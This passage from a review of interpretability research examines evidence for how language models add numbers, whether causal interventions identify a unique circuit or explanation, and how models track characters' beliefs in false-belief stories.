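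Finally, the researchers set the circles to a different sum and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. It did, but only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company that took part in the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Other information about the sum may outweigh the circles at their normal size, or the probes used to find the circles may have missed part of what the model uses.

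### Other shapes and longer numbers

The circle of months shows that a shape in a model's activity may have nothing to do with the computation under study. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, therefore split the usual claim into four parts and test each: a probe can read a quantity, the activity for that quantity forms a particular shape, the shape belongs to that quantity rather than a related one, and the model's output depends on it. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, and looked only at activity at the equals sign.

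Whenever the data clearly favored one shape, the shape was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (which combines two circles). The researchers say this refines the helix account, but the plain helix they tested had only one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's has four.

Ownership was much rarer than readability. Of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and setting, 81 percent had a shape that could have come from a related quantity, and only 46 combinations passed all four tests. This count is strict, because some quantities can hardly have a shape of their own. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7. Shapes that passed the ownership test affected the output no more often than shapes that failed it.

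Their ablations are more useful for comparing models. In GPT-J, removing everything the probe could decode about a quantity lowered addition accuracy by an average of 21.5 points, and removing only the shape lowered it by 15. In Llama, the drops were 6.3 and 2 points. The shape accounts for 70 percent of the effect in GPT-J but only 32 percent in Llama, which fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's weaker results for Llama. They built their case mainly on GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues built theirs mainly on Llama 3 8B, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

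Models that write one digit at a time need another method. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, adds three ten-digit numbers. In a shorter example, 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The other columns contribute 14 tens and 11 ones, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the first digit of the answer is 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the 1.51 as a continuous amount and rounds it down. If the true amount is 1.98, a slight overestimate produces a carry of 2 and a digit that is one too high.

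The model's errors do cluster where this amount is close to a whole number, and its last-layer activity changes smoothly with the amount. The model again combines an exact part, the column sum, with a rough estimate of size, but here the estimate is not an angle. The evidence comes mostly from probes, and the researchers infer the model's carry from its wrong digits by assuming that it added the column correctly.

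### Whether the two accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark name one. These claims conflict as stated, but many of the observations fit both accounts. Waves can reproduce any pattern that repeats every ten numbers, including the rule "the result ends in 2", so periodic activity is not evidence against the use of rules.

The two teams also measured neurons at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to a neuron's input, whereas Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation, after the neuron has suppressed weak inputs. Suppose the input is a wave of period 10 that peaks at 1 when the sum ends in 2 and is 0.81 when the sum ends in 1 or 3. If the neuron responds only to inputs above 0.9, it activates only when the sum ends in 2. In such a neuron, the wave and the rule "ends in 2" describe the same process, one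 at the input and the other at the activation.

The accounts may also cover different stages. The rules are clearest in late layers, where neurons raise the logits of particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues did not explain how a neuron that responds to a range of results combines the two numbers. Circles could combine them in earlier layers, and late neurons could then respond to the result. This would not explain everything, because one late neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to multiples of 8, a pattern that is hard to build from waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues more generally that models run several mechanisms side by side.

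An experiment could distinguish between these readings by changing the circles while recording the rule neurons. After a model has formed the sum 12, researchers would rotate every circle by the angle that represents adding one, without enlarging it, so that the circles encode 13. If the model reads the circles through the rules, the neurons for "ends in 2" should become inactive, those for "ends in 3" should become active, and the model should answer 13. Holding those neurons at their earlier activations should then restore the answer 12. If the circles are only a by-product, neither the neurons nor the answer should change. If the model uses both circles and separate rules, some neurons should change with the circles while others continue to promote 12.

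Feucht and colleagues needed a tenfold boost in Llama, which points toward the last outcome there. GPT-J's larger losses under ablation make the first outcome more likely in that model. Even then, the procedure would be general only within limits, because GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. Unlike the schoolbook method, rotation that works for two-digit numbers may not carry over to longer ones.

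## Whether interventions single out one mechanism

Interventions support both accounts of how language models add. This can happen because an intervention tests only the predictions researchers derive from an explanation, so a rival explanation that makes the same predictions for every tested change passes the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable by the field's own standards.

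### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed through different intermediate steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first.

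Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both:

- Starting from circuits, they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent readings as a series of logical steps.
- Starting from algorithms, they tested two and found 159 ways to match the steps to groups of neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches.

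One circuit can have many interpretations because a neuron's activity rarely takes only two values. Suppose a neuron's activity equals the number of its two inputs that are true. A researcher who counts both 1 and 2 as "true" will interpret the neuron as "at least one input is true", while one who counts only 2 will interpret it as "both inputs are true". The rest of the circuit rules out some interpretations, but in these networks several always remained.

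As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms.

These totals overstate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four input combinations, so an explanation has few cases to match. When the researchers trained one network on up to four logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell. A language model performs far more tasks than these networks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but it is also far larger, which might increase it. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

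### Different circuits for one task

Language models are often tested on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for circuits that do this. They penalized the reuse of connections from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, or 4.1 percent of the connections in either. Each circuit ranks the right name above the other every time, even with all connections outside the circuit set to zero.

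It is less clear that the intact model uses both circuits. When the researchers removed either one, the model preferred the right name only about 46 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. Yet what remained still contained more than 90 percent of the other circuit. Either the 96 connections that the circuits share are vital, or the other circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. Chen and colleagues think both circuits operate in the intact model, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that a large model has enough connections for a search to assemble many working circuits from them.

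Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the text. For example, after "A B C D", some unrelated tokens and then "A B C", the right answer is "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. They extracted 75 circuits, three per model in each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed condition).

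In the largest model, two circuits from the same condition overlapped by only 38.5 percent on average, barely more than the 36.6 percent for circuits from different conditions. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers added the connections found in only one condition to the core shared by all five. The added connections helped on the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as on the condition they came from. A larger core, shared by most conditions, recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model but the smallest.

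Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their search method samples from many interchangeable circuits. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that depend on different components, and the same tests detected that difference. However, the tests compare connections between whole components, so they could miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

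A circuit that looks like one mechanism can also combine two. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, its faithfulness was 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately. The mixed circuit combined parts of those two separate circuits, which scored poorly on each other's tasks. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on additions.

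They then compared variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. A mechanism may therefore stay intact when the frequency of the tokens changes, but changing the form of the question often brings in other parts of the model.

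### How many neurons a changed answer needs

Researchers often report that changing a group of neurons changes the model's answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how much of such a group is necessary. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. When Yavuz copied in the activity of 12 neurons from a run on a simpler question, who the main character is, the model preferred "Simba". The same method worked for 28 of 32 combinations of question and model, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Random neurons never had this effect.

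Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's preference. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer, but only four of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz separated the two groups at a difference of 4 between the logits of the two answers, and chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

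Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the difference by 0.5. Reversing a difference of 2 takes five neurons, so the 12 include two separate sets that can do it. Reversing a difference of 4 takes nine, and any two sets of nine must overlap. A group of neurons can therefore look unique or replaceable depending on how large a change researchers require.

The result can also depend on how researchers disable the neurons. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the lead of the right answer by 27 percent, but replacing their activity with activity from other capital questions left the lead almost unchanged. These neurons are about equally active on every question, so setting them to zero removes a constant signal that the model relies on, but apparently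 no information about any particular city. A researcher who only set them to zero might have concluded that they store knowledge of capitals, and the usual comparison with random neurons would have supported that mistake.

### Dormant pathways

To find where a model stores a piece of information, researchers often train a search to look for the direction in its activity whose replacement changes the output as desired. According to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, such a search can create a route that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes the three internal values (*x*, 0, *x*), and combines them:

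`output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third`

The output is always *x*, and it comes from the third value. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

If we run the network on 1 and patch in activity from a run on 5, but only along the direction that mixes the first two values equally, the internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third value, which carries the number in every normal run, is still 1, so someone judging by the output alone would wrongly conclude that the patch had found where the network stores its number.

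Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on the task with Mary and John. In an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, they searched for a direction that records which name came first. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, whereas replacing the entire layer's activity slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. For a direction in the residual stream, the same test lowered the reduction much less, from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

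Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They note that the patch in the MLP layer changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also argue that the test would reject even the third value in the small network, because removing the ineffective part of that direction leaves an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

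That calculation depends on the vector's length. Removing part of a direction shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues do not scale it back to its original length. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5, so both directions pass the test in the small network. In GPT-2, the comparison with the entire layer is more convincing evidence. If replacing the entire layer does not push the answer toward the wrong name but a patch within it does, the patch probably tells us little about how the model normally chooses.

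Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, as a first approximation, the effects of patching separate parts of a model's activity add up to the effect of patching all of it. If patching everything moves the output by 10 and patching one part moves it by 30, patching the rest must move it by about −20. A larger effect from patching one part than from patching everything therefore doesn't show that researchers have isolated the information more cleanly.

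Searches that reward a larger effect tend to find such parts. In one small model that judged film reviews, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the search to match the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared. Even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound shows some excess, as patching the full residual stream scored 123.6 percent.

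### Components that compensate for ablation

Ablation has the opposite problem, because it can make an important component look unnecessary. In GPT-2, researchers found backup attention heads that take over much of the work of choosing a name when the main heads are switched off. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a simple formula:

`output = x + f`

Here *x* is one component's contribution and *f* is a later component's response. If researchers set *x* to zero and the output does not change, the later component may have compensated for the loss of *x*. It may instead have been cancelling *x* before the ablation, in which case the output was already zero. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by checking only whether ablating *x* changes the output.

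Backup suggests a component that waits until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose instead that the compensating components were already at work. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal of these core neurons step by step and measured how much later components contributed:

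`contribution = own + γ × λ`

The signal strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The other two numbers, *own* and γ, are fixed for each component. For example, if *own* is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, which counts against the verdict, and 1 when the signal is gone, which supports it. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it seems to compensate for the missing signal.

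Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the values in between with a typical error of 9 percent of the component's range, which is evidence against a sudden switch. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share with a negative γ may be different among other components.

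### Flexible maps and the choice of labels

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof requires a few assumptions, mainly that every layer's activity still distinguishes all possible inputs. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the activity, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activity to produce that answer, so that the map performs the computation researchers attribute to the network.

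The problem also arose when Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with random parameters against an algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John. With flexible maps, these untrained models reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on new examples. Maps restricted to rotating the coordinates came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. An untrained network is therefore a useful control.

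Restricting the maps creates its own problem, since a simple map may fail only because researchers chose the wrong variables. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board. The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of the squares, while more flexible probes misclassified fewer than 2 percent. When Li and colleagues used the flexible probes to change the encoded board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board. The network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

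In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent. Linear probes now read the board almost perfectly, and adding a simple vector was enough to change a square. To see why the labels matter so much, write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The color of a disc is then

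`color = owner × turn`

where +1 means black. A linear probe can only add up weighted values, and no weighted sum of owner and turn gives the right color in all four cases. The network's representation was simple, but the researchers' first question about it was not.

Interventions succeeded with both color and ownership labels, so success alone did not show which of the two the model encodes. Copying activity between two games could distinguish them. Suppose a square holds a black disc in both games, with black to move in the first and white to move in the second, and researchers copy the activity for that square from the first game into the second. If the activity encodes color, the model's predictions should stay the same, but if it encodes ownership, the model should now treat the disc as white's and predict different legal moves.

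### Ways to narrow the choice

Preferring the smallest circuit or the simplest explanation did not single out one explanation in the networks Méloux and colleagues studied. Chen and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 with only three connections, and after they removed any one of the three, their search still found other good circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of parts an explanation mentions, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They cite two papers, one of them *A Toy Model of Universality*, that gave inconsistent explanations of the same network. Besides simplicity, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to whether an explanation succeeds on new data and whether small changes to it would make it worse. Both criteria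 penalize explanations that researchers can adjust to fit any result.

Méloux and colleagues suggest applying causal abstraction more strictly, so that an explanation must account for all of the network's activity and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. This standard would count against a circuit that works only when the rest of the model is switched off. But it is demanding for language models, since even the most detailed accounts of how they do addition leave part of the computation unexplained.

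Another reply is that many of these differences don't matter for the question being tested. Someone who wants to know whether a model copies a token or guesses it doesn't need to know which of several interchangeable circuits does the copying. The Pythia results support this reply, since circuits with little overlap did the same job. But the reply has a limit, because Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms in one network, and the accounts of addition also differ on the algorithm. Researchers then have to ask whether the remaining explanations differ on the capacity itself.

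### What partial understanding can exclude

If they agree on a point, researchers can rely on that point without choosing between them. Suppose a model correctly names Paris as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It may have worked out that the country is France, or it may have linked "Eiffel Tower" and "capital" directly to "Paris". Consider three hypotheses:

- P: the answer depends on the country, which one group of neurons encodes.
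- Q: the answer depends on the country, which a different group encodes.
- R: the answer comes only from the direct link and does not depend on the country.

An intervention can rule out one mechanism without showing which of two others the model uses. For example, researchers might replace the model's encoding of France with that of Spain and see whether its answer changes from "Paris" to "Madrid". If it does, they can reject a mechanism that predicts the answer will stay "Paris", but they can't tell apart two mechanisms that both predict "Madrid".

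Such an argument is only as strong as the evidence for "P or Q". A patch found by a search that rewards the answer "Madrid" might work through a pathway that the model never normally uses, so activity copied whole from a question about Spain would be more convincing. That activity must also come from a point before the model has worked out the capital, or the patch may just copy "Madrid". A failed intervention is weaker evidence, because the model may encode the country in several places and researchers may have changed only one. Excluding R also leaves open a mixture, in which the direct link contributes to the answer or produces the answer to other questions.

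## How models track beliefs in false-belief stories

Behavioral tests have shown that some language models take account of what a character saw, but not how they do it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this mechanism inside three open-weight models in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They conclude that a model labels the characters, objects and contents of a story by order of appearance, then uses these labels to look up the answer when it reaches the question. In their most telling experiment, which uses two prompts, the model gives an answer that is wrong for both, as this account predicts.

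### The CausalToM stories

Activation patching needs closely matched prompts, which most theory-of-mind tests cannot supply. In one story from BigToM, an existing set of test stories, someone opens a gate to release floodwater. If the gate stays closed in the matched version, the rest of the story no longer makes sense.

Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of simpler stories in which two characters each fill one container. In one example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes is in one of the containers. Some versions add two sentences about visibility, for instance that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Under the instructions, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and the model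 should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container.

Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer, and whether he has a belief about the cup depends on whether he can see Carla. Nobody in these stories believes anything false, because nobody changes a container's contents after filling it.

Of 15 models tested, only the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B scored above 80 percent both with and without the visibility sentences. Their scores ranged from 88 to 97 percent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72 percent without the visibility sentences and 31 percent with them. Each patching experiment used 80 items that the model had answered correctly, so the results do not explain the model's errors.

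### Labels, addresses and pointers

The researchers call the basic operation a lookback. The model copies a label to two places. One copy, called the address, sits next to information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, called the pointer, sits at the place in the text where the model needs that information. An attention head then finds the address that matches the pointer and copies the payload to the pointer's position.

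Attention heads are well suited to this kind of matching. A head computes a vector called a query from the current token's activity and a vector called a key from each earlier token's activity. It then distributes its attention according to

`weight on an earlier token ∝ exp(query · key / √d)`

where *d* is the length of these vectors. If the value in parentheses is 5 for "beer" and 0 for "coffee", the head gives "beer" about 148 times as much weight. The pointer and the address do not have to be identical, as long as they produce a large product.

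In the story about Bob and Carla, the labels are "first" and "second". Prakash and colleagues call them ordering IDs. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. If the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model performs two lookbacks:

1. *Binding lookback.* While reading the story, the model stores the labels "first character" and "first container" at the word "beer" as an address, with the label "first drink" as the payload. When it reads the question, it copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the final token, where they serve as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so the model retrieves "first drink".
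2. *Answer lookback.* The label "first drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same label at the word "beer", and this time the payload is the word.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines "first character" with "second container". No drink has that address, so the answer should be "unknown".

A lookback requires two copies of the same label, one where the information is and one where the model needs it. An induction head, the component that continues repeated patterns, instead relies on information that the model has passed from one token to the next.

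### An answer found in neither run

To test the answer lookback, the researchers patched the final token, the colon after "Answer". Their conference slides, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, show an example with two stories. The question in both is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original story, described above, the model answers "coffee". In the other, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water, and the model answers "tea".

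Suppose we copy the activity at the final token from the second run into the first. The result depends on what that activity contains:

| Content of the copied activity | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The word "tea" | tea |
| The name "Carla" or the word "cup" | coffee |
| The label "first" | beer |

In Llama-3-70B, copying the activity from any layer between 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", which is wrong for both prompts and which the model had not answered in either run. Copying from layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to hold a label at first and replace it with the word between layers 52 and 56.

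The result was the same whether the researchers replaced all the activity at the final token or only a part they had found by searching. Such searches can find pathways that a model does not normally use, but replacing all the activity avoids this problem. The test alone does not show whether the label belongs to the drink or to Carla and her cup, since all three come first in the second story.

Other experiments test the binding step. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences, so that "beer" carried the labels for "second". They then copied the activity at each drink from this run to the same word in the original run. When they did this at layers 33 to 38, the model answered "beer" to a question it had previously answered with "coffee", as expected if it finds a drink by its address.

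The researchers also swapped the labels at the character and container tokens. This changed the answer only when they held the activations at the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise, the model copied the new labels to both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. If the labels merely correlated with the answer, we would not expect this difference.

These results suggest the following sequence in Llama-3-70B:

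| Layers | Place in the text | Information the model holds there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and containers | their own order labels |
| 33–38 | drinks | the address and the drink's own label |
| 34–52 | final token | the label of the right drink |
| after 56 | final token | the drink itself |

### When one character can see the other

If Bob can observe Carla, he also knows that the cup contains coffee. The researchers propose a third lookback for this case. The model creates a label for the visibility sentence, keeps one copy at that sentence as an address, and sends another to the later tokens as a pointer. The payload then adds what Carla knows to what Bob knows.

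To test this, the researchers took a story in which one character could not see the other and copied in the model's activity from a story in which the character could. They checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. Replacing the activity at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing it at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when they made both replacements. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch, since either replacement alone changes only the address or only the pointer.

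The gap would also appear if the model moved the information to the question over several layers, so that for a while neither place had all of it. The success of the double replacement is also weak evidence, because the two replacements together cover nearly every place where the model could keep information about visibility. Prakash and colleagues have not established what the payload is. Performance fell when they blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences, and they speculate that the payload is the order label of the character being observed. The visibility lookback is therefore much less certain than the other two.

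### How far the lookback result carries over

The same experiments gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, though the researchers replaced only whole activity vectors in these models. They also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, which does include false beliefs. The pointer and the answer appeared at similar layers, the pointer at layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. But the parts of the activity that carried the pointer differed significantly between the two sets of stories, so a tool trained to read it in one set might fail in the other. The researchers call the BigToM evidence preliminary because they could not run all of the experiments on that dataset.

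All three models tested still succeeded on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks when the story did not mention visibility, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same two lookbacks. None of the models consistently solved the version with visibility sentences. A model can thus have a working lookup system and still fail to work out who knows what when a story adds a third character.

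Longer lists also make order labels less reliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied this in *Mixing Mechanisms*, using lists that don't involve beliefs. One list says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. They patched in activity from another list, where Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. If the model looks up the answer by order, it should now answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it looks up Ann's name, it should answer "ale", and if it uses a direct pointer to the word "pie", it should answer "pie".

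In longer lists of 20 groups of three items, a small Gemma model relied almost entirely on order for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, order explained only about 20 percent of its answers, and names and direct pointers mattered more. A formula combining all three predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Order alone scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. All nine models tested, including versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, mixed the three methods. A model reading a novel with a large cast probably needs more than order to find the right character.

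### Which alternative routes the lookbacks exclude

The patching results are strong evidence that the model isn't reciting memorized answers. CausalToM draws on 103 characters, 21 containers and 23 contents, which allows about 2.2 billion two-character stories per template if every combination is possible. More importantly, the researchers could make the model answer with a different drink by changing a label. This also counts against word association, because the patched model answered "beer" to a question about a cup, even though cups are more closely associated with coffee.

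However, the model could get many of these answers by recording who did what. When the story does not mention visibility, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", and the binding and answer lookbacks would work for either question. Stories that mention visibility require the model to connect seeing with knowing, but the instructions state that connection, so the model might only be following a rule in the prompt. The mechanistic evidence is also weakest for these stories.

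Because CausalToM contains no false beliefs, it cannot show how a model separates a character's belief from a conflicting fact about the same object. The experiments also lack a matched task that doesn't involve minds, so they don't show whether the lookbacks are specific to beliefs.

### A shared slot and a router

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied conflicts between belief and reality, which CausalToM leaves out. Their models read, for example, that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. A model should answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked for the fact. The researchers mainly used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

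They propose that a "value slot" at the color word holds the color, and a separate "router" at the question determines whether the model reports the believed color or the real one.

To find the slot, they searched for a small part of the model's activity that, when copied from another example, changes the answer about a belief. In the main tests, copying the same part changed answers about reality 87 to 95 percent as effectively, so it does not distinguish belief from reality. This is not very surprising, because a part that encoded only the color would also pass the test. A probe in one Qwen model could tell perfectly whether a color word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence, but that information was not in the part that controlled the answer.

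The test of the router follows the same logic as the test that produced "beer". The model usually completes "The cup is" with the real color, red. The researchers replace part of the model's activity at the end of this prompt with activity from a text about another object, such as a hat that Anna believes is green. The model should then answer "green" if the copied activity contains a color, or "blue", the believed color of the cup, if it contains an instruction to report the belief. The models answered "blue" every time. The reverse test, from belief to reality, was equally successful.

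The routers for belief and reality are largely separate, since using either one for the other's task recovered at most 28 percent of the effect. The models also seem to use both routers in normal operation. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 95.6 percent to zero, and removing the reality router reduced it on reality questions from 100 percent to 2.2 percent. Removing random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

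One control failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief signal into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. The copied activity therefore contains something besides the choice of belief over reality. Another limitation is that the prompts follow only a few templates.

Steele and colleagues also looked at beliefs that a model has to infer. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. When the researchers changed whom Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99 percent of cases. They suggest that a lookback puts an inferred belief in the slot, whereas a belief stated in the text goes there directly. But they tested this step only by changing the text, and did not locate it in the network.

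### Belief heads

A third account comes from Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*. Mechanist is an AI system that proposes, runs and checks experiments on other models. It tested small models on prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with a fact the models learned in training. For example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. The model then completes a sentence about where James thinks the final is or where it actually is.

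In Pythia-1B, one attention head in layer 4 mattered most for questions about belief, and three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 mattered for questions about reality. The table shows accuracy before and after ablation. The test compares only two answers, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Heads removed | Belief questions | Reality questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| The belief head | 34% | 71% |
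| The three reality heads | 100% | 21% |

Removing random heads changed little, and the model's general ability to predict text barely suffered. Wang and colleagues conclude that models develop separate belief heads for the two kinds of question. They report similar heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5, but in larger models, handling reality questions involves more heads, with a set of 25 needed in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B.

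A model could answer the belief questions by copying. The prompt states that James believes the final is in Los Angeles and then repeats most of that sentence up to the missing place, so a model that continues the repeated pattern will write "Los Angeles" without representing anyone's belief. If so, the reality heads stop the model from copying, which would explain why belief questions became easier without them and why the model learned to answer belief questions early in training and reality questions later. One result does not fit this explanation, because removing a head that only copies should make reality questions easier, but accuracy on them fell slightly. The heads clearly influence the choice between the two answers, but this evidence is not enough to call one of them a belief head.

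### Whether the three accounts agree

The studies used different tasks and explain different steps, so their results do not directly conflict:

| | Prakash and colleagues | Steele and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the belief | an action the character performs or sees | a statement, or what the character sees | a statement |
| Main competing answer | the other drink, or "unknown" | a fact stated in the text | a fact learned in training |
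| Proposed mechanism | matching order labels | a router that selects a value | separate attention heads |
| Smallest model with the mechanism | 14 billion parameters | 7 billion | 0.5 billion |

The lookback and router accounts are the most compatible. In both, the model goes back to the story when it reaches the question, and the signal that selects an answer is separate from the answer itself. A lookback could retrieve what a character did or saw, and a router could determine whether the model reports that or the real state of affairs.

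It is less certain that the router and the lookback are parts of one mechanism. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper about contexts such as fiction and the past, describe them as two stages of one mechanism. In their paper on belief, they say only that the router may be close to the lookback's pointer, and that this needs to be tested on the queries that attention heads use. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, report a result of this kind in Qwen2.5-14B. They changed a signal that separates false-belief from true-belief stories, and later heads shifted their attention between an object's old and new locations. Copying only the changed queries into an unaltered run also shifted the model's preference, but by less, so the signal seems to work partly through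 the queries.

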